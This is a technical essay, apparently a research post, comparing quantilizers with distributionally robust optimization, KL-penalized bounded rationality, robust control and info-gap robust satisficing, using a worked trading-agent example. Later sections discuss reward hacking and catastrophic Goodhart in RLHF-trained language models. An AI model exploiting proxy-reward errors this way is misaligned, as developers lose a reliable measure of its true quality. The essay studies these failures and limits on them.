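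The two rules can also choose differently. An adversary limited by a probability ratio can only reweight outcomes that the reference distribution already allows. If E always earns 20 in the firm's market model, no reweighting produces a crash, and a DRO agent that trusts this model picks E. Its guaranteed value under the hidden cost budget is −10, the same as a maximizer's. DRO does protect the agent when the model includes the crash but understates its probability.

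The quantilizer is closer to what Kuhn and colleagues call the optimistic counterpart of DRO, which plans for the best distribution in the set. People can be optimistic in this way about things they don't control. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) models a person who picks the option with the highest upper-tail average, as if bad outcomes had no chance of happening. With q at 0.2, such a person would expect a score of 9 from a randomly chosen human trade but get 4.3 on average. A quantilizer actually averages 9, because it chooses its own action.

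Kuhn and colleagues omit randomized decisions and optimization over favorable distributions from their survey, describing both as important but more advanced topics. A quantilizer combines the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also separates robust training criteria from Taylor's proposal, though it lists both under limited optimization.

The quantilizer's whole problem can still be written as DRO by treating the adversary's division of the cost budget among the actions as a probability distribution. Because the adversary can divide the budget in any way, this is the extreme case in which DRO reduces to robust optimization.

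Researchers had already overlooked a similar connection in the older literature. Rockafellar remarked in 2018 that people working on DRO did not seem to realize their subject was a branch of the theory Artzner and colleagues began. Kuhn and colleagues now describe the link in their introduction.

### Other distances, other assumptions

DRO offers many ways to measure how close one distribution is to another, and a designer could use any of them to restrict an agent. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An agent allowed to move 20% would move all of it from A to E. It would then pick E 21% of the time, for an expected proxy utility of 7.9. But it would pick E 21 times as often as people do, so its guaranteed value would be only 1.6.

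Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability moves as well as how much of it moves. If strategies D and E were similar, an agent under this limit could turn D into E while using little of its allowed distance.

Each distance suits a different belief about hidden costs. The table starts from the usual budget k and gives the assumption under which each limit is useful.

| Added assumption about hidden costs | Limit on the agent | Largest expected hidden cost |
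|---|---|---|
| None | Probability ratio of at most 1/q | k/q |
| No cost exceeds M | Total variation of at most r | k + M × r |
| Costs differ by at most L per unit of distance between actions | Wasserstein distance of at most d | k + L × d |

The last two bounds follow from the definitions and standard dual forms of the distances. They can be much tighter than k/q when M or L is small. But if individual costs have no limit, only capping the probability ratio limits the loss, so Taylor's cap is the natural choice for designers who trust nothing but the human average.

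### The same set in robust statistics

Peter Huber's contamination model, from the 1960s, describes data in which some observations are faulty. The observed distribution is a mixture in which most of the sample comes from the distribution a statistician wants to study and a fraction ε comes from an arbitrary other source.

The quantilizer's cap also describes a mixture. If p ≤ γ/q, then subtracting q × p from γ never leaves a negative probability, so

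γ = q × p + (1 − q) × r

for some other distribution r. In the trading example, human behavior is 20% the quantilizer's distribution and 80% a mixture that picks A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Someone watching the human traders could imagine that a quantilizer secretly makes one trade in five. A trader who causes harm only at the human average rate can't contain a one-in-five component that causes harm at more than five times that rate, and this is the cost bound again.

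In Huber's terms, the quantilizer treats 80% of the human data as contamination. A statistician who discarded that much usually couldn't tell which of the remaining data were genuine. The quantilizer avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate a true distribution. It discards A and B only because their scores are low. A statistician trimming outliers might instead start with E, whose score of 20 is twice the next highest.

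Taylor first reached the bound through a similar picture in an earlier post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, about a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom after studying ordinary ones. The designers might restrict the learned distribution to burritos the machine can make. If those have a total probability of one in a million, the restriction could make a dangerous burrito a million times more likely. Taylor called the logarithm of the highest probability ratio the "bits of unnaturalness" and showed that when there are few bits, the machine's distribution "fits under" the natural one and the increase in expected cost is limited. A 0.2-quantilizer has about 2.3 bits, and each further bit doubles the bound. The post had appeared by mid-July 2015, when a comment elsewhere linked to it, two months before the September post on quantilizers.

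One reader there preferred the highest ratio rather than KL divergence because it seemed harder to exploit. Another warned that bounding the loss does not bound how much worse the agent does than a random actor. The agent may also lose benefits that the score omits, the problem Carey later analyzed.

### What data can settle

With enough independent records of market returns, a firm that uses DRO can choose the radius of its set so that the set contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. The worst-case expected profit of its plan is then a lower limit on the plan's true expected profit, with at least the same confidence. Kuhn and colleagues describe how fast the radius can shrink as the number of records N grows. For one likelihood-based distance, a radius proportional to 1/N gives the least conservative confidence bound in the limit of large N. Taylor's theorems take the cost budget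 k as given and don't provide a comparable way to choose it.

Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 human trades and find no hidden harm. If the trades are independent, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 human trades are harmful. If no trade can do more than 1,000 of damage, the average hidden cost is then below 0.3, the budget in the example. But if one trade could do 100,000 of damage, the same result only supports a budget of 30, and even imitation no longer has a positive guarantee.

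The record is therefore useful only to designers who can also limit the worst possible harm. If that limit is tight enough, they don't need a quantilizer. In the trading example, if no hidden cost can exceed 12.5, always picking E guarantees at least 7.5, as much as the 0.2-quantilizer does. Statistics help the quantilizer most when designers can rule out astronomical harm but not large harm.

Reviewers must also be able to recognize harm. If they rely on the same understanding as the score, they may miss the same harms. Data on investment returns doesn't have this problem, because a loss shows up in the account whether or not anyone expected it.

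*Embedded Agency* adds that some failures don't appear until optimization is strong. It distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which appear at roughly successive levels of optimization. The mildest is the statistical form that affects the newspaper seller. The last is adversarial, and *Embedded Agency* argues that early tests tend to miss it because an outside adversary has an incentive to wait until testing is over, and an adversary produced by the system's own search won't appear until the search is powerful enough. Ordinary human trades are evidence about weak optimization, so collecting more of them may not help.

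*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* comes closest to giving a quantilizer an adjustable radius. It defines the set of utility functions that fit what the designers know about the proxy, then looks for the distribution over policies with the best worst case over that set. As information about the proxy improves, the set shrinks and the agent optimizes harder. The toy example uses an artificial distribution of values, so it doesn't show where real designers would get that information. Designers still have to justify their choice of set, as they do with the penalties in robust optimization.

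Data are more useful for estimating the base distribution. In a record of 1,000 trades, E might appear ten times, which is compatible with a true frequency from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true frequency is 0.5%, the record overstates it twofold, which loosens the cap just as a faulty predictor does. A designer could borrow from DRO by calculating each cap from the lowest plausible frequency, which would limit E to about 2.5% of choices instead of 5%. This would also make the agent most cautious about rare actions, which have the least data and can have the largest hidden costs.

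### Quantile maximization is a different rule

Economists have a rule with a confusingly similar name, quantile maximization. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies people who judge each uncertain option by one quantile of its possible payoffs and pick the option with the highest value at that quantile. Charles Manski had examined such choices in 1988. Using the lowest quantile gives maximin, using the highest gives a rule that considers only the best possible payoff, and using one in between gives a less extreme rule, such as maximizing the median.

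Suppose strategy E earns 100 one time in five and otherwise nothing, while the other four strategies earn their usual scores with certainty. E still averages 20, so a maximizer of expected profit picks it. Its median is 0, so a median maximizer picks D. Its 90th percentile is 100, so someone who judges by that percentile picks E.

A quantilizer compares different actions and picks at random from the best of them, whereas a quantile maximizer compares the possible outcomes within each action and almost always has a single best choice. The quantile maximizer also has no base distribution of trusted actions, and nothing limits how often it picks a rare one. If E earns 20 with certainty, every quantile of its payoff is 20, so a quantile maximizer picks E whichever quantile it uses, even though E's guaranteed value is −10.

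The rules do share one useful property. Rostek stresses that quantile maximization depends on the order of the payoffs, not the distances between them, so it needs no precise utility numbers and outliers don't dominate it. Once the designers have fixed q, a quantilizer likewise needs only the order of the actions' scores. Raising E's score from 20 to 2,000 would not change how often a 0.2-quantilizer picks it. But choosing q from a cost budget does require the actual numbers, and with a score of 2,000 the procedure would lead the designers to pick E every time.

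## Bounded rationality with an information cost, and its imaginary adversary

The strongest candidate for an earlier version of the quantilizer comes from research on bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited time and computing power that Simon began. The theory, developed by 2014, limits how far an agent's own choices may depart from a base distribution, as a quantilizer does. Like DRO, it includes an adversary, but this one attaches costs to the agent's choices, whereas the adversary in DRO picks a distribution near the reference.

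### A charge for departing from habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that already has habits, in the form of a prior distribution over actions. Deliberation changes the habits, and the theory charges the agent for the change. With the base distribution γ as the prior, the agent maximizes

(expected U) − (1/β) × KL, where KL = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/γ(a))

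The setting β measures how cheap deliberation is. Later papers call the whole expression the free energy, after a similar one in physics.

The logarithm follows from a few requirements on the cost of making an uncertain event certain. The cost must depend only on the event's probability, be higher for less likely events, and be the same whether the change is made in one step or two. Only a multiple of −ln(probability) meets these requirements. Similarly, in physics, a piston that pushes a freely moving gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature does work proportional to −ln p.

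With β = 0.3, a trading agent that always picks E pays ln(100)/0.3, or about 15.4, because E has a base probability of 0.01. That leaves only 4.6 of E's score of 20. The agent does better by spreading its choices, and the best distribution is

p(a) ∝ γ(a) × exp(β × U(a))

This is called an exponential tilt because it multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. At β = 0 the agent follows the base probabilities, and as β grows it becomes a maximizer. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) contains the trade-off, so the rule is about four years older than the quantilizer.

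Both rules start from a distribution of ordinary actions, favor higher scores, choose at random, and move from imitation to maximization as one number changes. They stay near the base distribution for different reasons. Ortega and Braun assume that the utility function is correct, and their agent stays close because deliberation takes resources. A quantilizer stays close because its score may be wrong. A faster computer would therefore justify raising β in Ortega and Braun's model, but not lowering q in a quantilizer.

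Ortega and Braun connect their rule to Simon's satisficing through random search. An agent that calculated the best balance between payoff and effort would face a harder problem than the one it was trying to avoid. They therefore suppose that the agent draws options at random, remembers the best so far, and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. In their example, options are worth from 1 to 10 and each draw costs 0.02. The average gain from another draw keeps shrinking, and the best stopping point is about 35 draws.

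They also prove that the distribution of the best of m draws approaches an exponential tilt with β = m as m grows. This gives limited support, because when m is large both distributions put nearly all their probability on the best option anyway. The theorem doesn't establish that they agree for an agent with few resources.

### The trading agent under a KL charge

The table compares the tilt at β = 0.3 with the 0.2-quantilizer.

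| Action | Base probability (%) | 0.2-quantilizer (%) | KL agent (%) | KL agent's probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0.5 |
| C | 15 | 75 | 19 | 1.3 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 9 | 2.3 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 46 | 46 |

The two agents have almost the same KL divergence from the human traders. It is ln 5, or 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), for the quantilizer and 1.62 for the KL agent. Yet the KL agent picks E 46% of the time. Its expected proxy utility is 12.6, compared with 9 for the quantilizer, but an adversary who puts a hidden cost of 30 on E reduces that by 13.8. The KL agent's guaranteed value is therefore about −1.2, compared with 7.5 for the quantilizer.

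KL divergence permits this because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Raising E from 5 times its base rate to 46 times increases the logarithm only from 1.6 to 3.8. The agent picks A and B less often than people do, so their terms in the average are negative. These slightly outweigh the positive terms from C and D, so E's term alone is larger than the total divergence.

A smaller β makes the agent more cautious but doesn't solve the problem. Under the usual cost budget of 0.3, the best β is about 0.07, which guarantees a value of 4.2, compared with 4.0 for plain imitation. The tilt always raises E's probability by a larger factor than any other strategy's, so E is always a good target for the adversary.

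The same weakness appears in the number of draws the agent needs. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, describe a way to sample from the tilt exactly. The agent draws an option from the base distribution and accepts it with probability exp(β × (U − T)), where T is an aspiration level at least as high as the best score. With T at 20, the trading agent always accepts E, accepts D 5% of the time, and accepts A less than 0.5% of the time.

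Grau-Moya and Braun show that this takes at least exp(KL) draws on average. For the trading agent, that minimum is about 5, but the average is 46, the same as its highest probability ratio. The argument that limits a satisficer's hidden cost also applies here, so 46 suggestions from human traders can have up to 46 times the average hidden cost of one. The 0.2-quantilizer's exp(KL), highest probability ratio and average number of draws are all 5.

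### Ortega and Lee's adversary

In April 2014, seventeen months before Taylor's first post on the cost bound, Ortega and Lee proved in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the KL penalty implicitly contains an adversary. They used the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which describes a convex curve by its tangent lines. At any point, the curve is as high as its highest tangent, so a convex penalty equals a maximum over linear penalties. A linear penalty on p amounts to a fixed cost C(a) for each action a, plus a constant.

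Their Lemma 1 applies this to the KL charge:

−(1/β) × KL = min over C of [−Σ p(a)C(a) + Σ γ(a)exp(βC(a))] − (ln β + 1)/β

To check it, set the derivative with respect to each C(a) to zero. This gives p(a) = βγ(a)exp(βC(a)), so the worst cost for each action is

C(a) = (1/β) × ln(p(a)/(βγ(a)))

Substituting this back recovers the left-hand side. The last term of the lemma doesn't depend on p and can't affect the agent's choice. Dropping it gives Theorem 2, which says that an agent that maximizes the free energy is also solving

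maximize over p the minimum over C of Σ p(a) × (U(a) − C(a)) + Σ γ(a)exp(βC(a))

The agent chooses its probabilities, and then an imaginary adversary subtracts a cost from each action. The second sum penalizes the adversary for these costs. Because γ weights the penalty, a cost on an action that people rarely take adds little to it. The quantilizer's maximin problem has the same first sum, but it limits the γ-weighted average of the adversary's costs instead of penalizing their exponentials.

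When both sides play their best, U(a) − C(a) is the same for every action (Theorem 4). In the trading example, the adversary's costs for A to E are −1.2, 1.8, 4.8, 6.8 and 16.8, so every strategy is worth 3.2 after costs. The agent then has no reason to prefer one strategy to another, a known property of a Nash equilibrium with randomized strategies. Ortega and Lee conclude that agents randomize to protect themselves against costs of this kind.

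A's cost is negative, which makes it a hidden benefit. Taylor's adversary can't assign negative costs, so A and B stay below the other three actions and the quantilizer never picks them. The KL agent's adversary raises A to the same value as every other action, and the agent still picks A 10% of the time.

### From a penalty to a budget

Eight years later, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the result to other divergences and to agents that make many decisions. Ortega was one of the authors. They also replaced the adversary's penalty with a budget, which makes the two rules easier to compare. For a KL charge, the adversary may choose any costs that satisfy

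Σ γ(a)exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1

For every cost function in this set, the agent's expected true value is at least its expected proxy utility minus KL/β. In the example, the budget lowers each of the adversary's costs by 4.0, so all five strategies are worth 7.2 and the KL agent is guaranteed an expected value of 7.2. The 0.2-quantilizer is guaranteed only 3.6 against this adversary. Each rule does best against the adversary it was designed for, and the choice between them depends on which budget describes the real hidden costs.

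Because of the exponential, large hidden costs use up the adversary's budget quickly. A hidden cost of 30 on E would use 0.01 × exp(9), or about 81, when the whole budget is 1. Even if the adversary gave enormous benefits to all the other strategies, it could put at most 15.4 on E. For a strategy that people choose once in a million trades, the limit is about 46, whereas Taylor's budget of 0.3 allows a cost of 300,000. An agent with a KL charge therefore assumes that rare actions can be only moderately worse than they look, and it picks E so often because this assumption rules out a crash.

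In return, the KL agent gets some protection that the quantilizer lacks. In Carey's problem, only imitation has a guarantee if hidden benefits can be unlimited. Under the exponential budget, hidden benefits of any size still don't allow unlimited harm elsewhere, so the KL agent keeps its guarantee. Someone who can justify assuming that budget has good reason to prefer the tilt.

A small grid world in Brekelmans and colleagues' experiments shows that the adversary can raise rewards as well as lower them. An agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward the pill and raises the reward for moving toward the water.

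### The economists' version

The adversary in economics is older and distorts a different distribution. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) consider a decision maker who has one model of the world and fears that it is somewhat wrong. A malevolent second agent replaces the model with one that is worse for the decision maker, and incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two models.

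Suppose a firm's model says E earns 24 nine times in ten and loses 16 the rest of the time, for an average of 20. With a penalty of 10 per nat for changing these probabilities, the adversary raises the chance of a loss from 10% to 86%. Adding the penalty to the new average gives E a value of 5.5, so the firm picks D, which earns 10 for certain. But if the model says E always earns 20, the firm picks E, as a DRO planner would, because the adversary can't introduce a loss that the model rules out.

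In this theory, KL divergence measures how far nature's behavior departs from the model. The theory doesn't tie the decision maker's actions to what people usually do. Ortega and Lee penalize the agent for changing its own distribution, and their adversary changes the payoffs. The mathematics is similar, but only their version has a trusted distribution over actions.

Hansen and colleagues show that several decision makers, though described differently, make the same choices. One plays against the malevolent agent, another is more averse to risk, and another believes a particular pessimistic model. Hansen and colleagues recommend keeping all the versions because some are easier to solve and others easier to interpret. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent (2023) later separated doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is quite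 right. Taylor is concerned with a different doubt, about whether the decision maker has written down the right objective.

### What each budget assumes

The difference between the quantilizer and the KL agent is how the adversary's budget counts large costs. Each average in the table is over the base distribution, and the last two columns give the quantity that determines the agent's loss.

| Adversary's budget | Bound on expected hidden cost | Quantity compared | 0.2-quantilizer | KL agent |
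|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of c is at most k | k × highest ratio | Highest ratio | 5 | 46 |
| Average of c² is at most s² | s × √(1 + χ²) | √(1 + χ²) | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Average of exp(βc) is at most M | (KL + ln M)/β | KL | 1.61 | 1.62 |

The bound for squared costs follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last bound follows from Lemma 1 once the costs are shifted. Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption about correlated rewards also leads to chi-squared divergence (χ²), which some methods for training agents use as a penalty.

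Each row of the table assumes more than the one above it. A cost with a finite average can have an infinite average square, and one with a finite average square can have an infinite average exponential. The KL bound requires the strongest assumption, that the average exponential is finite. A designer who is willing to assume only a finite average can use only the cap on the ratio.

Rényi divergence puts all three measures on one scale. It has an order, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, it equals KL divergence at order 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and it approaches the logarithm of the highest ratio as the order goes to infinity. For the KL agent, these three values are 1.62, 3.08 and 3.83. For the 0.2-quantilizer, all three are ln 5, because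 it multiplies the probability of everything it might pick by 5.

Ortega and Lee noted that their transformation also works for other penalties. With no penalty, the adversary can't change anything. Penalties that are powers of the probabilities, including ridge and lasso, give the adversary a power-function cost, and the quadratic risk penalty of modern portfolio theory gives it a quadratic cost. They added that one can also start from an adversary's costs and work back to the penalty. Starting from nonnegative costs that average at most k gives the quantilizer's penalty, k times the highest probability ratio.

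Their list doesn't include that case. Their paper therefore has priority for the general method and for an adversary whose costs are weighted by γ, but not for the quantilizer's cap or guarantee. They had no reason to limit the plain average, because their agent was short of computing power, which gives no information about how bad a rare action might be.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

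The same formula is now common in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to maximize the predicted reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the best policy is again an exponential tilt.

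Developers add the penalty partly because the reward model is a proxy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses Brekelmans and colleagues' result to justify one method with such a penalty as protection against the worst reward error within the exponential budget. This justification depends on the assumption that real errors fit the budget.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. If the errors c are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(βc) is infinite for every positive β, so no finite budget covers them. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

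Suppose the starting model's chance of earning a reward above t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Another policy copies the starting model except once in 100,000 answers, when it gives an answer that earns more than a million. This adds at least 10 to its average reward, and its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003 nats. Giving an answer that earns more than a billion once in 100 million answers would add just as much, with less than a five-hundredth of the divergence.

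This trick fails with lighter tails. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t), adding 10 to the average in the same way would require close to 10 nats however large t was, because the logarithm of the ratio would grow as fast as the reward.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy almost never differs from the starting model, so if true utility has a light tail, the policy's average true utility is close to the starting model's and nearly all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A cap on the probability ratio would prevent it. The policy gives some answers 10¹³ times as often as the starting model does, and with a cap of 5, those answers could add almost nothing to the average reward.

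Heavy tails also limit what a quantilizer can achieve. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that samples from the base distribution, restricted to outcomes whose reward exceeds a threshold. This agent is both a satisficer and a quantilizer. If the error in the reward is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true utility eventually falls back to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises, because an extreme reward is then almost certainly due to an extreme error. Lowering q too far therefore wastes effort even when it does no harm, since the agent does only as well as imitation.

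If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Independence is a strong condition, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility, but vary only when true utility is close to its average. Selecting for very high reward then brings true utility back to that average.

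### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The results were mostly consistent with light-tailed reward distributions, but those for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

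Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart needs a large gain in reward with a small KL divergence. Both reward models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a stronger search could still find a heavier tail.

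If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why training against a reward model eventually makes real answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true quality. They also conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Cohen and colleagues' result about predictive base models is a separate reason not to rely on the penalty, because it concerns errors in the base distribution rather than the reward.

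Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it could make matters worse for a trading agent. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, and if the reward stops changing beyond a certain gain or loss, the agent can get the same reward for losing a million as for losing a billion.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) observes that KL divergence is the standard measure of distance but that there is no universal reason to use it. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 bounds the expected reward for a class of heavy-tailed distributions where limiting KL does not. In the example with a reward of a million, the policy's divergence is 0.0003 nats at order 1 but 18 at order 2, so even a loose limit at order 2 would exclude the policy.

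Developers can also try to keep the agent where its score is accurate, even if that is far from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that reward models tend to be more accurate for policies where small changes have little effect on the objective, and steers training toward those policies. This worked better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments.

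Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, bring Hansen and Sargent's adversary into the same setting. They treat the reward of each answer as uncertain and let an adversary distort its distribution, again with a KL penalty on the distortion. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 20 and the other two at −10. With a penalty of 10 per nat, the adversary lowers the answer's value from the average of 14 to 4.3, which is still above the worst score.

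Developers who combine several reward models commonly take the average score, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that their formula approaches the average score as the adversary gets weaker and the lowest score as it gets stronger, and that it matches the variance rule exactly when the uncertainty is normally distributed. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, they suggest conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. The method protects against a harmful answer only if at least one reward model gives it a lower score. If all ten models score an answer at 20, the adversary cannot reduce its value by reweighting them, however harmful the answer is.

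## Info-gap theory and robust satisficing

Designers had to say how much each adversary discussed so far could do before they could choose a rule against it. In robust satisficing, the chooser instead starts by fixing an acceptable outcome, as Simon's satisficer does, and then looks for the option that stays acceptable under the largest error. This could suit the designers of a trading agent, who may find it easier to name an acceptable result than to estimate harm that nobody has recorded.

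### The largest error an option can survive

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, made this rule the center of info-gap decision theory, which he set out in a 2001 book. The theory is for decision makers who have a best estimate but don't know how wrong it might be. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) gives the example of a forecast that the sea will rise by 1 centimeter per decade. The sea might rise faster or fall, and the forecasters can't put probabilities on these errors.

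Info-gap theory surrounds the estimate with nested sets of possibilities, one for each size of error. The size, α, is called the horizon of uncertainty. At α = 0 the set contains only the estimate of 1 centimeter, and at α = 2 it contains every rate from −1 to 3. Nobody has to say where α stops. An option's robustness is the largest horizon at which it meets the requirement whatever the truth turns out to be:

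robustness of d = the largest α such that loss(d, u) ≤ L for every u in U(α, û)

Here d is the option, û is the estimate, U(α, û) is the set of possibilities within α of the estimate, and L is the largest acceptable loss. A sea wall that can handle any rise up to 4 centimeters per decade has a robustness of 3, and one that can handle up to 6 has a robustness of 5. If all that matters is keeping the town dry, the second wall is better. In *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, Ben-Haim (2020) compares this rule with ordinary optimizing, which picks the option that does best if the estimate is right.

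Stricter requirements leave less room for error. Ben-Haim, quoted in Sniedovich (2022), says that an outcome predicted from the best available knowledge has no robustness to errors in that knowledge. For example, Strategy E is worth 20 only if it has no hidden cost, so a firm that requires 20 can't tolerate any.

### Choosing without probabilities

Schwartz and colleagues argue that people often ought to choose this way. They describe a student with offers from several colleges. The usual advice is to list what matters, give each item a weight, score every college and pick the one with the highest total. But the student is guessing at the scores and also at the weights, because a seventeen-year-old's interests may change. Other influences, such as a roommate or a romance, are hard to even list.

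Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the student ask which college would still be good enough if the guesses were wrong. Suppose Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. Swarthmore becomes a poor choice if that professor leaves, but Brown remains good enough even if two leave. Someone saving for retirement can likewise ask which investments would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of which have the highest expected return.

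They read Simon as recommending satisficing because people can't calculate the best option, and as holding that an ideal chooser with unlimited capacity should still maximize. Their own argument is about missing information. If no amount of research could supply the probabilities, calculating faster wouldn't help, so their standard applies to ideal choosers too. Taylor's problem is also one of missing information, because extra computing power doesn't reveal a harm that the designers left out of the score.

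A critic might propose adding robustness to the utility function and continuing to maximize. Schwartz and colleagues reply that confidence in an outcome is not itself an outcome, since confidence, unlike cash, can't be deposited in a bank. Any enlarged utility function also rests on estimates, and its user should ask how wrong those could be. This is a good answer to someone who admits to having no probabilities, but it will not persuade a Bayesian who thinks a reasonable person can always supply some.

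Info-gap theorists also say that, under certain conditions, the more robust option is more likely to succeed. Ben-Haim (2016), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, calls results of this kind proxy theorems. Without such conditions, robustness can be a poor guide to the chance of success, because an option counts as failing at a given horizon of uncertainty if it fails under any possibility within that horizon, however unlikely.

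### Do the probabilities come back?

In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the same norm in a related method, Robust Decision Making, which RAND Corporation researchers developed around 2000 for long-term policy. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do acceptably well in a wide range of them. In one study, Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 combinations of economic and climate assumptions to compare carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a mix of the two.

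Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this method depends on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. To say that a policy succeeds in more futures than its rival, an analyst has to weight the futures somehow, and counting them equally looks like giving them equal probabilities. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had already noted in 1972 that their own robustness criterion gives the same answers as maximizing expected utility with equal probabilities, if every satisfactory outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0.

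One possible reply is to count probability distributions instead of futures. If the evidence doesn't single out a correct distribution, then no single distribution is the true one, so a share of them is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad think this reply may work, though they are unsure how many people it will persuade. The same argument doesn't apply to futures, because exactly one of them will happen.

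Info-gap theory is less exposed to this objection because it measures distance from the estimate rather than counting. Still, comparing distances requires a common scale. If all three of Brown's biologists are about to retire, being able to survive two departures is not much of an advantage, and a student who treats one departure as the same size of error at both colleges ignores this. Any argument about probabilities then becomes an argument about the scale. For a quantilizer, the base distribution sets the scale, since it determines how large a hidden cost on each action must be to use up a given amount of the budget.

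Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why analysts should look for policies that are often satisfactory rather than policies that are often the best. They compare the two approaches to voting rules, with each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If a second mix is added and splits the 60% evenly, the tax wins with 40% of first choices. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one mix would also approve the other, so the tax would not win just because of the split.

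The argument requires a fixed standard. Analysts at RAND usually call a policy acceptable if it comes close enough to the best one available, so adding or removing an option can change which of the others pass. In the trading example, if strategies within 13 of the best score are acceptable, the standard is 7 when E is available. Without E, the standard drops to −3 and even A passes. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes, because a runaway greenhouse effect, for example, would be a catastrophe even if it turned out that nothing could have prevented it.

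They stop short of endorsing robust satisficing, because other voting rules that need no threshold might be better still. They also distinguish it from Simon's search rule, because it compares options that are all in view at once. In the trading example, however, the two lead to the same choices.

### From a required value to q

For the trading agent, the best estimate is that the proxy utility is correct and every hidden cost is zero. The cost budget k becomes the horizon of uncertainty. If the firm requires an expected true value of at least r, a rule with probabilities p meets the requirement when its guaranteed value is at least r:

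E_p[U] − k × (highest probability ratio) ≥ r

Solving for k gives the rule's robustness:

largest tolerated k = (E_p[U] − r) / (highest probability ratio)

For a required value of 7, the 0.2-quantilizer tolerates values of k up to (9 − 7)/5 = 0.4. The table compares the quantilizer with other rules.

| Rule | Expected proxy utility | Highest probability ratio | Largest k if 7 is required | Largest k if 4.3 is required |
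|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.3 | 1 | Never reaches 7 | 0 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 6.6 | 2 | Never reaches 7 | 1.15 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 9 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Always C | 8 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 0.05-quantilizer | 12 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Always E | 20 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The 0.2-quantilizer is best for a required value of 7, and the 0.5-quantilizer for 4.3, the average score of the human traders. No rule outside the table beats them. To see why, let t be a rule's highest probability ratio. Its expected score can exceed r only through actions that score above r, and it picks each of these at most t times as often as people do:

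E_p[U] − r ≤ t × Σ γ(a) × max(0, U(a) − r)

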